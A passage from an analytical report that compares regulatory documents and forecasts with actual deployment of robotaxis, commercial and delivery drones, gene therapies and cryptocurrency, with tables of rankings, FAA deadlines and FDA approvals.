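Germany passed a law in 2017 for cars that sometimes need a driver to take over, and another in 2021 for cars that need no driver within an approved area. The 2021 law made Germany one of the first countries with a complete national framework. The German transport ministry aimed to have such vehicles in regular operation by 2022, but at the end of 2025 companies there were still testing with safety drivers.

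In 2017 Britain's finance minister, Philip Hammond, said that fully driverless cars would be on British roads by 2021. Britain passed a law on insurance for automated cars in 2018 and a broader Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The government expects to finish implementing the 2024 act in the second half of 2027, but in 2025 it decided to allow commercial pilots from spring 2026. Waymo has chosen London for one of its first foreign services, though in September 2026 Holt described the company's international expansion as still ahead.

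China has no national statute like Germany's. City governments issued permits, and ministries issued guidelines. In August 2022 Baidu, the Chinese search company, began charging for rides in cars with no driver inside in Wuhan and Chongqing, nearly two years after Waymo had done so in Phoenix. By late October 2025 Baidu was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week.

Germany had a law but no company ready to use it. The United States and China had companies that had spent years and billions of dollars on the technology, and local officials willing to let them run it. Japan is a partial exception because its law did make a driverless service possible, though only a slow shuttle on a fixed route. The law allowed such services from April 2023, and a month later small electric carts began carrying passengers along a path in the town of Eiheiji.

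### KPMG's readiness rankings

The consulting firm KPMG tried to forecast which countries would do well. Its Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index scored them on policy, technology, infrastructure and public acceptance. It covered 20 countries in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 30 in 2020.

| Country | KPMG rank in 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Main law | Public robotaxis with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2025 |
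|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1, 1, 2 | National law on experiments, 2019 | No |
| Singapore | 2, 2, 1 | National law on trials, 2017 | No |
| United States | 3, 4, 4 | State laws from 2011 | Yes, from 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 5, 7, 9 | National laws, 2018 and 2024 | No |
| Germany | 6, 8, 14 | National laws, 2017 and 2021 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 8, 9, 8 | National traffic law, 2024 | Yes, in Abu Dhabi from 2025 |
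| China | 16, 20, 20 | City permits and ministry guidelines | Yes, from 2022 |

The 2020 edition of KPMG's index predicted driverless service slightly better than chance. Two of its top ten countries had driverless robotaxis by the end of 2025, compared with one of the other 20. With only three such countries, one more in either group would change this result. More importantly, the index missed China, which had robotaxis but ranked in the bottom half of every edition, and the two countries it ranked highest had no driverless service.

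The category scores are more useful. In 2018 the United States ranked first for technology but tenth for policy and legislation, where Singapore ranked first. KPMG treated the patchwork of state laws as a weakness. These differing laws made national planning harder, but they also meant that Waymo needed only one willing state to begin. An index that gave more weight to technology and less to policy would have been more accurate about the United States, but still wrong about China.

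### Whether, when and where

NHTSA's attention correctly signaled that driverless cars would arrive, though the agency made no bold prediction. In 2013 it declined to say whether they were feasible on all roads, and in 2026 they still run only in limited areas, almost entirely as taxis. The public cannot buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

The oldest forecast, NHTSA's from 2013, has been the most accurate on timing. It gave a range of ten to twenty years, or 2023 to 2033, and robotaxis went from a handful of cities to 14 between 2024 and 2026. But the range was wide and the forecast described changes to driving in general, so it could hardly have been wrong. The January 2016 claim was more specific and less accurate. It was fair for partial automation, which drivers could already buy, but for fully automated cars it came almost five years before the first public service in a single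 metropolitan area and about a decade before anything that could be called widespread. The British and German target dates also passed without a service, so all three of the more specific forecasts were too early.

NHTSA's documents did not indicate where driverless service would begin. The closest the Department of Transportation came was in January 2017, when it named ten official proving grounds for testing, in states including Michigan, Iowa, Texas and California but not Arizona. It dropped the designations in 2018, two years before Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix.

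A permit for a named company to carry the public was a much better sign of coming driverless service than any policy paper. Baidu started charging for driverless rides as soon as it had its permits in 2022, and Waymo did the same in San Francisco in August 2023. But such a permit gives almost no warning, and Arizona, where driverless service began, didn't require one for a car to drive itself.

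## Drones: a 2012 mandate and the wait for long-range flight

Unlike Waymo, which could run driverless taxis without asking a federal regulator, drone companies needed federal permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls US airspace, and for years it prohibited commercial flights by drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) unless it had approved the operator individually. Such a requirement means the regulator's decisions can set the date of deployment, so drones are a better test than cars of how much official documents matter.

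Drones reached the market in two steps, several years apart. Businesses now routinely use small drones within the pilot's sight for work such as filming and surveying. Companies also fly drones out of the pilot's sight for paying customers, to deliver packages or inspect miles of power line, but only with special permission from the FAA. As of December 2026, the agency still had not issued a general rule for these longer flights.

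### From a ban to a deadline

In February 2007 the FAA issued a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Nobody could fly a drone in US airspace without specific authority, and the agency acknowledged that it would have to develop new standards, according to *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007) from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots. Government agencies could apply for authorization, and the aviation news site AVweb reported at the time that the FAA had granted more than 50 authorizations in two years. Private companies could fly drones only under experimental certificates, while hobbyists could still fly model aircraft for sport.

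The FAA was responding to a technology that already existed. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had greatly increased demand for drones, and AOPA counted about 155 designs in development at as many as 50 companies and government bodies. But most of these were not the cheap camera drones that later became common.

In February 2012 Congress passed a law ordering the government to plan for the safe integration of civilian drones into US airspace by September 30, 2015. The law also required six test ranges and a final rule, due in August 2014, for drones under 55 pounds. Section 333 let the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, clear some drones to fly before the rules were ready. Another section barred the FAA from writing new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby under a community organization's safety guidelines.

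The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014) reported that the FAA had completed 9 of the act's 17 drone provisions and would miss both the 2014 and 2015 dates. The auditors thought it "uncertain when and if" full integration would happen. They cited unresolved regulatory and privacy questions as well as technical problems. Drones had no mature system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and could lose the radio link to their pilots. An advisory committee had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards. In a 2012 simulation, adding only four drones to the traffic around small and medium-sized airports significantly affected safety and controllers' workload.

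Those problems mattered most for drones that share the sky with airliners. They were much less serious for a three-pound camera drone flying below 400 feet within its pilot's sight, but the FAA was also late with the rule for small drones.

### Exemptions and the 2016 rule

The FAA first used its Section 333 power on September 25, 2014, more than two and a half years after Congress granted it. It exempted six film and photography companies backed by Hollywood's trade association, according to AIN's *Unmanned Aircraft Exemption Requests Now Exceed 50* (2014). By August 12, 2015, the FAA had granted 1,162 exemptions, a count UPI reported that week. Many were for filming, farming, real estate and inspecting power lines and bridges. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 in all.

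Until August 29, 2016, a business could avoid the requirements written for manned aircraft only by getting an exemption, according to the safety campaign Know Before You Fly. A general rule known as Part 107 took effect that day, two years after Congress's deadline. Exempted companies had needed a pilot licensed to fly manned aircraft, but under Part 107 anyone aged 16 or over could qualify by passing a written test and a security check. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds and stay within the pilot's sight, normally below 400 feet, in daylight and away from bystanders. In 2021 the FAA amended the rule to allow some flights at night and over people without a waiver, according to a history of the rule by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

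Within two years of the rule taking effect, the FAA had certified 100,000 drone pilots. The number was nearly half a million by September 2026, according to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026). Pilot and exemption counts aren't directly comparable, because one exempted company could employ several pilots, but such growth would have been hard to reach through individual exemption applications.

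The evidence that the law held back commercial use is stronger. Hobbyists could buy and fly the same machines without the exemption that businesses needed. When the FAA opened a drone register in December 2015, almost 300,000 hobbyists signed up in the first month, while the agency granted only 5,541 business exemptions over the whole life of the exemption program. The drones were cheap and they worked. Businesses wanted them too, and some flew them illegally. In 2013 the FAA issued a penalty against a drone operator for an allegedly reckless commercial flight, and it had to win an appeal to establish that its rules covered small drones.

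Commercial flight within the operator's sight therefore counts as a hit. The lead time from the 2007 notice was seven and a half years if deployment began with the first exemptions, when customers could legally hire a drone operator and keep doing so, or nine and a half years if it began with Part 107.

### The FAA's forecasts of drone numbers

The agency writing the rules was poor at estimating how many drones would use them.

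| When the FAA made the forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2014 | About 7,500 active drones in the US within five years | Owners had registered about 385,000 commercial drones by the end of 2019 |
| March 2016 | Commercial sales of 2.7 million drones in 2020 alone | The whole commercial fleet was well under a million in 2020 |
| Early 2017 | About 440,000 commercial drones by 2021 | More than 600,000 |

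The 2014 forecast that the inspector general reported was too low by a factor of about fifty, even with hobbyists' drones left out of the outcome. This was probably because the FAA was thinking of the larger aircraft for which operators sought its certificates. Two years later, as Part 107 approached, the agency's forecast was just as clearly too high. Its 2017 forecast was closer, perhaps because by then it had a register to extrapolate from.

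In 2025 the FAA expected the commercial fleet to pass one million by the end of that year and reach 1.18 million by 2029, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). The forecast implies that growth has slowed sharply, to about 4 percent a year. The 2014 figure would have led readers to dismiss the market, while the 2016 figure predicted a larger boom than the one that occurred.

### Delivery: Amazon, Wing and Zipline

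Part 107 did little for delivery companies. The FAA can waive the rule's requirement to keep a drone in sight, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Such a company needs an air carrier certificate, which the FAA designed for small airlines, and exemptions from requirements that make no sense for an aircraft without a cockpit.

When Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced the company's delivery drones on television in December 2013, he ruled out a launch before 2015 because he didn't expect FAA rules any sooner, and guessed that the service might be four or five years away. Allowing a few years beyond the official timetable was sensible, but he was still too optimistic. Amazon made its first deliveries to American customers in December 2022, nine years after the forecast, in one town in California and one in Texas.

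The FAA caused only part of that delay. It certified Amazon as an air carrier in August 2020, more than two years before the company's first drone delivery, and Amazon's drones crashed repeatedly in tests during that time. By May 2023 Amazon had made about 100 deliveries, against a target of 10,000 for the year. The FAA also required Amazon to post observers along its routes until May 2024, when it let the drones fly out of sight without them. By the end of 2025 Amazon was delivering by drone in several metropolitan areas, including Phoenix and San Antonio.

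Wing, a sister company of Google, moved faster. In April 2019 it became the first drone company to receive an air carrier certificate, and that October it began delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia. That service was part of a federal program, described in the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, that tested drone operations from 2017 through 2020. Pilot programs don't count as deployment here, so the better date is April 2022, when Wing opened a commercial service in the suburbs of Dallas. That makes the lead time for delivery 15 years from the 2007 notice, or ten from Congress's mandate, about twice as long as for drones flown in sight.

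In October 2016 Zipline, a California company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, where the government had agreed to the service and was its customer. Its small fixed-wing drones flew far beyond their operators' sight and dropped their cargo by parachute. In the United States, Part 107 had taken effect two months earlier and required pilots to keep their drones in view. Zipline didn't begin deliveries there until 2020, when it carried medical supplies in North Carolina during the pandemic.

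Rwanda attracted Zipline for reasons besides permission to fly. Hospitals there urgently needed blood, which doesn't keep long, and the roads were slow. One national health service could sign a contract for every hospital. American hospitals with refrigerators and paved roads had less reason to pay for drone delivery. But Zipline's aircraft worked in Rwanda four years before American customers could use them, so immature technology can't explain why the US came later. Similarly, Wing opened a service in Canberra, Australia, six months before the one in Virginia.

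In both cases, the deciding factor was permission for a particular company to operate, as it was for robotaxis. Rwanda had no long history of drone regulation, while the FAA had been publishing documents for nine years.

Zipline had made one million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, and two million by January 2026. Wing had made more than 350,000 by early 2024. Both companies' totals include flights outside the United States, so they overstate the deliveries that the FAA's permissions made possible. They also leave out inspection and police work. According to GAO, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, for companies, public safety organizations and individuals.

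These businesses are small next to the parcel industry, and each depends on permission it negotiated for itself. An earlier GAO review found that the FAA had not clearly explained to applicants how it evaluated their requests.

### Part 108, the rule for long-range flight

The FAA convened a committee on long-range flight in June 2021. Amazon and Wing had seats on it, and its 70 recommendations became the basis of the draft rule, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies that were already flying, or nearly ready to, helped design the rule for their own business. Wing had been serving Dallas for more than three years when the draft appeared on August 7, 2025.

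The draft, known as Part 108, would replace most individual waivers with two kinds of authorization. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (short for "beyond visual line of sight"), operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would need a permit, which the agency could issue quickly. Those with larger fleets or heavier and faster drones would need a certificate, which would require a thorough review. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with cargo and would fly at or below 400 feet. Manufacturers would show that their aircraft met industry standards instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. People supervising flights wouldn't need pilot certificates, because the company as a whole would be responsible for safety.

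The FAA would still approve each area of operation. Part 108 would therefore be a form of prior approval too, though a faster one.

#### Who gives way

The most disputed provision concerns right of way. A drone flying under Part 107 must yield to every other aircraft. Under the draft, a long-range drone would have priority over a manned aircraft except in four situations, listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026):

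- The manned aircraft is broadcasting its position electronically.
- Either aircraft is in the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The manned aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The flight is over the most densely populated kind of area.

A delivery drone approaching a crop duster at 100 feet must yield if the crop duster carries ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts the aircraft's GPS position. Otherwise, the crop duster must yield, even though its pilot may never see the drone. Many low-flying aircraft can legally fly without the transmitter.

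The FAA chose this arrangement because a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. GAO found that most of the FAA's existing waivers rely on drones that receive these broadcasts. Cameras, microphones and radar can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but they either add weight or work only in some conditions. The agency had considered requiring every aircraft below 500 feet to carry a transmitter, but decided against it because of the cost.

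Private pilots objected that the draft would shift risk onto those who were already using the airspace. AOPA asked the FAA to keep the existing rules, under which the more maneuverable aircraft generally gives way, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. Some drone companies instead wanted more manned aircraft to carry transmitters and drones to have no duty to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the draft discussed right of way.

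The best criticism, from CSIS, is that the draft confuses two kinds of danger. The number of people below determines how much harm a falling drone could do, but it is a poor measure of the chance of a collision in the air. The draft would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position over dense cities and around busier airports, but not over the nearly empty fields where crop dusters fly.

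On January 28, 2026, the FAA reopened comments on this part of the draft for 14 days. It would hardly have done so if it had expected to publish a final rule that week.

### Five missed deadlines

President Trump's June 2025 order on drones required the agency to issue a final rule by February 2026, according to EAA (2025), an association of recreational aviators. The law firm Pillsbury gives the limit as 240 days, which ended on February 1. The reopened comment period ran past that date.

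On July 10 the FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The text was still not public, so nobody outside the government could tell how the agency had resolved the right-of-way dispute.

A 2024 act of Congress gave the FAA four months to publish the draft rule and another 16 months to issue the final one (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Because the 16 months began with the draft, the agency's delay in 2025 moved the final deadline back nearly 11 months, to December 7, 2026. The FAA missed that deadline too, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

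| Deadline | Who set it | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Congress | Final rule for small drones | In force August 2016, two years late |
| September 30, 2015 | Congress | Safe integration of civilian drones | Incomplete in December 2026 |
| September 2024 | Congress | Draft rule for long-range flight | Published August 2025, nearly 11 months late |
| February 1, 2026 | The president | Final rule for long-range flight | Missed |
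| December 7, 2026 | Congress | Final rule for long-range flight | Missed |

The FAA missed all five deadlines, regardless of who set them, so a statutory deadline is a poor estimate of when a drone rule will arrive. It may still be useful as the earliest plausible date, which is how Bezos used it.

### Whether the rules set the date

For drones flown within the operator's sight, regulation controlled when commercial use began. The 2007 notice stopped ordinary businesses from using machines that hobbyists were soon flying in large numbers, and the exemptions and Part 107 let them start. The notice was a poor predictor of deployment, since it contained no date and the FAA still expected only thousands of drones seven years later. The first exemptions, in 2014, were a better sign that the commercial market was about to open, and they came nearly two years before the general rule.

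Delivery is harder to judge because its start depended on both the FAA and the companies' own progress. The FAA decided when Wing and Amazon could begin, but after receiving their certificates, Wing took six months to start and Amazon took 28. The draft of Part 108 came after delivery had begun, so it could not have predicted the start. In June 2025, two months before the draft, Wing and Walmart announced that they would extend drone delivery to 100 more stores. This counts against the theory that firms hold back investment until the rules are clear, at least for firms that already have permission.

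The drone industry's trade association said on the day of the last missed deadline that "operators have built their plans around it". If Part 108 matters, its effect should appear among smaller operators that can't afford to negotiate their own exemptions, and in the number of long-range flights. The rule may not be enough. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard it as a starting point for commercial scale, and in August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase of its BEYOND test program, covering flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo (2026), in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

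## Gene therapy: guidance in 1991, approvals in 2017

Doctors give gene therapy either by delivering genetic material directly into the patient's body or by taking cells out, modifying them in a laboratory and putting them back.

A company needs permission to sell a gene therapy, just as Amazon needed permission to deliver by drone. But small drones already worked while the FAA kept businesses from flying them, whereas no company had a gene therapy ready for approval when the FDA published its first guidance on the subject in 1991.

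### Oversight before there was anything to sell

In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set up a committee on recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have combined from different sources. In the 1980s the committee gained a subcommittee that reviewed proposed gene therapy trials in public. The FDA reviewed the same trials separately.

FDA staff began drafting guidance before any researcher had applied to run a trial, according to *Clinical Development of Gene Therapies*, a history by four FDA scientists (Lapteva, Purohit-Sheth and colleagues, 2020). The first application arrived in 1988. Researchers wanted to put a marker gene into immune cells from patients with advanced melanoma, to see whether the cells would survive and reach the tumors. The cells did both, but later failed as a treatment. Researchers first applied to treat patients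 with added genes in 1990, in one trial for melanoma and another for ADA deficiency, an inherited disease that leaves children without a working immune system.

The 1991 guidance covered how to test batches of cells, which animal studies to run and how to design trials. The FDA correctly expected trials, which are much easier to predict than products. People in the field had been bolder, expecting in the late 1980s that gene therapy would treat single-gene diseases within a decade, according to the review *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*.

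### A death and a series of leukemias

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a metabolic disorder called OTC deficiency, died in a gene therapy trial. Researchers had given him a working copy of the OTC gene inside an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, and his immune system reacted fatally to the virus. The FDA put the trial on hold. In March 2000 it asked everyone testing a gene therapy to send yearly reports on manufacturing, animal safety and the conduct of their trials, which they did for the next 14 years.

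A few years after Gelsinger's death, five children in trials for SCID-X1, another inherited immune deficiency, developed leukemia. Their treatment used a retrovirus, which splices the new gene into the patient's DNA, and in these children it had switched on a gene that causes cancer. A sixth child fell ill about 15 years later. Patients in trials for two other immune disorders, Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome and chronic granulomatous disease, also developed leukemia or abnormal cell growth.

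The FDA responded in 2006 with guidance on testing for viruses that can multiply and on watching patients for delayed harm, and added guidance on manufacturing in 2008. It therefore published more about gene therapy during the slump than during the optimism of the 1990s, so an investor counting documents would have drawn the wrong conclusion. According to an August 2009 copy of the FDA's *Approved Products* page, the agency had still not approved any human gene therapy for sale.

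### Three approvals in 2017, six drafts in 2018

The FDA announced its approval of Kymriah, a leukemia treatment, on August 30, 2017. In October it approved Yescarta, for a type of lymphoma, and in December Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness. Kymriah and Yescarta are made from the patient's own immune cells, modified in a laboratory to attack the cancer. Surgeons inject Luxturna under the retina.

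The lead time depends on what counts as gene therapy. The FDA approved Imlygic, a genetically modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanomas, in October 2015. The agency classed it as a virus that kills cancer cells, but it fits the FDA's current definition of gene therapy, and counting it would cut the lead time from 26 years to 24. *Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders* starts its timeline earlier, in 1998, because it includes antisense drugs, short strands of genetic material that block a gene's message. The FDA's 2009 page shows that the agency did not count those drugs as gene therapy, so 26 years is the better figure.

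In July 2018 the FDA published six draft guidance documents on gene therapy. Three updated its advice on manufacturing, virus testing and long-term follow-up. The other three, on hemophilia, retinal disorders and rare diseases, were its first on gene therapy for particular kinds of disease. The retinal draft came seven months after Luxturna's approval. The hemophilia draft came about four years before the FDA approved the first gene therapy for that disease, Hemgenix, in 2022. That gap is much shorter than the 26 years between the 1991 guidance and the 2017 approvals, probably because companies were already testing hemophilia treatments and the FDA wrote the draft for them.

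The FDA has continued to publish guidance. In October 2026, it set out a way to approve therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). On November 2, it issued final guidance on potency standards (FDA, 2026).

### What trial applications showed

Every gene therapy trial needs an application to the FDA, and Lapteva and colleagues counted these applications for 1988 to 2019. The yearly total rose until 1999, fell to a low in 2002 and stayed roughly level from 2003 to 2012. It then doubled by 2015 and doubled again by 2018. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that the number set records in 2017, 2018 and 2019, then leveled off in 2020 as the pandemic disrupted research.

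Most of the early work led to no product. Of the programs that applied between 1988 and 1998, 97 percent had stopped by 2019, after an average of 8.6 years. Of those that applied between 1999 and 2008, 67 percent had stopped. The share was 13 percent for later programs, but many were too new to have failed yet. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 2,335 gene therapy trials worldwide between 1989 and 2015.

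Lapteva and colleagues also report that the first six approved products took 6 to 12 years to go from first application to approval. Counting back from the approvals suggests that five entered trials between about 2005 and 2009, and the sixth in about 2013. None came from the 1990s boom, and five began in the flat years, when the total showed no sign of change.

Later events in a product's history were better signs of coming approval. All six products moved to a new commercial sponsor three or four years before approval. Five received the FDA's "breakthrough" status, which the agency gives to drugs whose early results suggest a large improvement over existing treatments.

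| Sign | Time before approval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 guidance | 26 years before the first product | It preceded the failures as well as the successes |
| Growth in applications, 1988 to 1999 | 18 to 29 years before the first product | Almost all of those programs stopped |
| Growth in applications from 2012 | About 5 years before the first product | The first products had mostly entered trials earlier |
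| A product's own first application | 6 to 12 years | Most products that enter trials fail |
| Transfer to a new commercial sponsor | 3 to 4 years | The figure covers only products that succeeded |
| Breakthrough status | 1.5 to 3 years | The figure covers only products that succeeded |

Trial applications therefore predicted approval better than guidance did, but mainly for someone following individual products. The total number of applications in the 1990s was as misleading as the guidance. Changing hands and winning breakthrough status look like good predictors partly because every therapy in this sample succeeded. A fair test would also count therapies that changed hands or won breakthrough status but never reached patients.

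### Why the vectors set the date

A gene needs a vector to enter a cell, usually a virus that scientists have altered so it can't spread, and each early vector had a serious flaw. Retroviruses gave lasting results because they insert the gene into the cell's DNA, but an insertion in the wrong place could cause cancer. Plasmids, small rings of DNA, carried less of that risk, but their effect faded quickly in cells that divide. Adenoviruses entered cells efficiently but could provoke the kind of immune reaction that killed Gelsinger. Their share of applications fell from 28 percent in 1998 to 6 percent in 2019.

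Researchers first proposed trials with adeno-associated virus (AAV) in 1995. AAV causes no disease, and different strains reach different tissues. But it can't multiply without a second "helper" virus, so manufacturers got low yields and struggled to remove impurities such as empty virus shells. Once they improved their methods, AAV became the most common viral vector in new applications. It carries the gene in Luxturna and Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019.

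The cancer treatments had a different problem. In the late 1980s researchers reported the first immune cells with artificial receptors that recognize a chosen target. These cells could find cancer but failed as treatments because they lacked a second activation signal, and researchers spent years redesigning the receptor. Yescarta still uses a retrovirus from the same family as the early vectors, so better vectors can't explain every approval.

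*Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2018) credits the progress to vectors that could reliably deliver genes inside the body. The FDA's review times support this explanation, though a commissioner has an obvious interest in blaming the science for a long wait. The FDA took 15 months to review Imlygic and between 6.5 and 8 months to review each of the next five products, and it approved all six at the first attempt. The reviews accounted for only months of a wait that lasted decades. The review times don't include the time spent meeting the FDA's trial requirements, which was longer.

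Better technology also led to a gene therapy for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, a disease for which early trials had caused leukemia and set the field back. The FDA approved the therapy, Waskyra, in December 2025. At the end of August 2026, the agency's list still had no gene therapy for OTC deficiency, SCID-X1 or ADA deficiency.

### China in 2003, Europe in 2012

In 2003, China became the first country to approve a gene therapy, 14 years before the United States did, which suggests that technology alone did not set the date. The product, Gendicine, went on sale in China in 2004 and uses an adenovirus to carry a tumor-suppressing gene into head and neck cancers. Introgen, a Texas company, developed a similar product, but in 2008 the FDA refused to accept its application for review. The Chinese and American regulators were looking at much the same technology but wanted different evidence.

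The European Union approved its first gene therapy five years before the United States, but routine use on any scale began in both at about the same time, with the same cancer treatments. The EU's first approval was Glybera, the AAV treatment that almost nobody used. In 2016 the EU approved Strimvelis for ADA deficiency, the disease treated in one of the 1990 trials, but patients had to travel to Milan to get it.

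A regulator's strictness can therefore shift the first approval by a decade or more. But Gendicine never won approval in the United States or the EU, and its early approval in China did not mean that Western approvals of gene therapies were close.

### The FDA's forecast for 2025

In January 2019, Gottlieb and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center that licenses these products, predicted that by 2025 the agency "will be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapy products a year". They based the figure on the products then in trials and on past success rates. BioSpace's *FDA Develops Guidelines to Handle Expected Influx of Gene and Cell Therapy Approvals* quotes the prediction.

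Other reports misstated the forecast. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Gottlieb and CBER Director Marks Deliver “State of Cell and Gene Therapy” Joint Statement* gave the range as 10 to 12. BioPharm International's *Cell and Gene Therapies Gain Streamlined FDA Oversight* reported 10 to 20 new products by 2025, which sounds like a total. The FDA approved 32 products from 2019 through 2025, well above a total of 20.

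The table's count of gene therapies through 2024 comes from Marks (2025), in *Updates on the FDA's Efforts to Accelerate Advances*. The wider count covers every product on the FDA's list *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, including engineered tissue and donated cord blood. Dates after 2024 come from the FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals* and its notices for 2026.

| Year | New gene therapies | All new cell and gene products |
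|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| 2023 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 5 | 9 |
| 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026, to September 23 | 4 | 6 |

The FDA approved five products in 2025, half the minimum it had forecast. One, Itvisma, is a new version of Zolgensma for patients aged two and over. The agency came closest to its forecast in 2024, when it approved nine products, but one of those was cord blood. The 2026 figure includes Tudriqev, a cancer-killing virus like Imlygic, and Tregzi, a treatment made from donor cells. The most recent product in the count is Fayuvi, for a fatal childhood brain disease, which the FDA (2026) approved on September 17.

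The FDA's forecast was too high by a factor of two, even though the agency could see every application and would itself make the decisions. Part of the error seems to be timing. In 2019 the FDA expected more than 200 new applications a year by 2020, so 10 to 20 approvals a year would mean that 5 to 10 percent of them succeeded, which isn't an unreasonable rate. But the first six products took about nine years on average to go from application to approval, so applications from 2020 would lead to approvals in about 2029. The approvals of 2025 had to come mostly from applications filed around 2016, before the second doubling was complete.

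If that explanation is right, the FDA should reach ten approvals a year before the end of the decade. If it is still approving five or six a year in 2029, it overestimated the success rate as well.

Companies also underestimated how long approval would take. Modina, Ruggles and Makower (2024), in *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States*, surveyed 26 investors and developers, and about 73 percent said that the process from first contact with the FDA to approval took longer than they had projected. Half blamed turnover among the FDA's reviewers. The sample is small and self-selected, so the survey is better evidence that respondents were frustrated than of what caused the delays.

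Some products also fail late. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy for the second time and accused the company of serious data integrity violations. *Fear Replaced by Understanding, Optimism, and Miracles*, in The Medicine Maker, quotes a 2023 interview in which Marks said that approving only two or three more gene therapies a year would be "a failure". The FDA has exceeded that rate, but gene therapy approvals have not grown since 2022.

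### Approval and use

Hospitals in the United States have treated paying patients with Kymriah and its successors since 2017, so gene therapy has been in routine use from that year. It counts as a hit, with a lead time of 26 years. The number of patients is still small. Novartis, which makes Zolgensma, said in 2023 that more than 3,000 people worldwide had received it, including those in trials. An MIT project cited by BioPharm International forecast 40 to 60 important cell and gene treatments by 2030, reaching about 50,000 patients.

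Prices are one reason. Kymriah cost $475,000 when it went on sale. Fayuvi's US list price is $3.95 million per patient, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Approves First Gene Therapy for Eligible Children With Sanfilippo Syndrome Type A* (2026). Such prices can end a product's sales even after approval. In 2021 the American company bluebird bio pulled Zynteglo, its treatment for an inherited blood disorder, from the German market when it couldn't agree on a price, and then left Europe.

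Low demand can also end sales of an approved therapy. Pfizer received approval for Beqvez, a hemophilia treatment, in 2024 and dropped it in February 2025, citing limited interest from patients and doctors. People with hemophilia already have other drugs that work. Beqvez was still on the FDA's list of approved products at the end of August 2026, because a license can remain in force after sales end. The FDA keeps a separate list of discontinued products, according to its *User Fee Billable Biologic Products and Potencies Approved Under Section 351* (2026). Anyone using approvals to measure deployment would need to check both lists.

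Regulators can also narrow an approval once patients are using the product. In November 2025 the FDA restricted Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, to patients who can still walk, and added its strongest warning, for liver failure (CGTLive, *Therapy Status Board*, 2026). A year later Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumors in patients who had received Zolgensma (McKenzie, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, 2026). Nine reports among thousands of patients don't establish that the treatment caused the tumors, but the FDA asked for long-term follow-up in 2006 because it was concerned about delayed cancers.

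## Cryptocurrency: rules written for a technology already in use

Unlike the developers of gene therapies, Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, asked nobody for permission. In January 2009 Nakamoto released free software that lets a network of computers keep a shared record of payments, called a blockchain, with no bank in charge. By July 2010 people could trade bitcoins for dollars on a website called Mt. Gox. The US Treasury did not explain how its rules applied to such businesses until March 2013.

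Cryptocurrency is therefore a miss, with a lead time of about minus two years and eight months. Officials did write early about Libra, a currency that Facebook planned, and about digital versions of national currencies, but Facebook's partners abandoned Libra and very few central banks have issued a digital currency.

### Holding, trading, paying and business use

Someone who bought bitcoin in 2017 and has kept it ever since is a holder, but hasn't paid for anything with it. A single adoption figure wouldn't show that difference, so each use needs its own measure.

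| Use | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | US adults who held or used any cryptocurrency, in the Federal Reserve's household survey | 8 percent in 2024 |
| Trading | Value that customers traded on Coinbase, the largest US exchange | About $1.2 trillion in 2024 |
| Payments | US adults who used it to buy something or send money, in the same Federal Reserve survey | 2 percent in 2024 |
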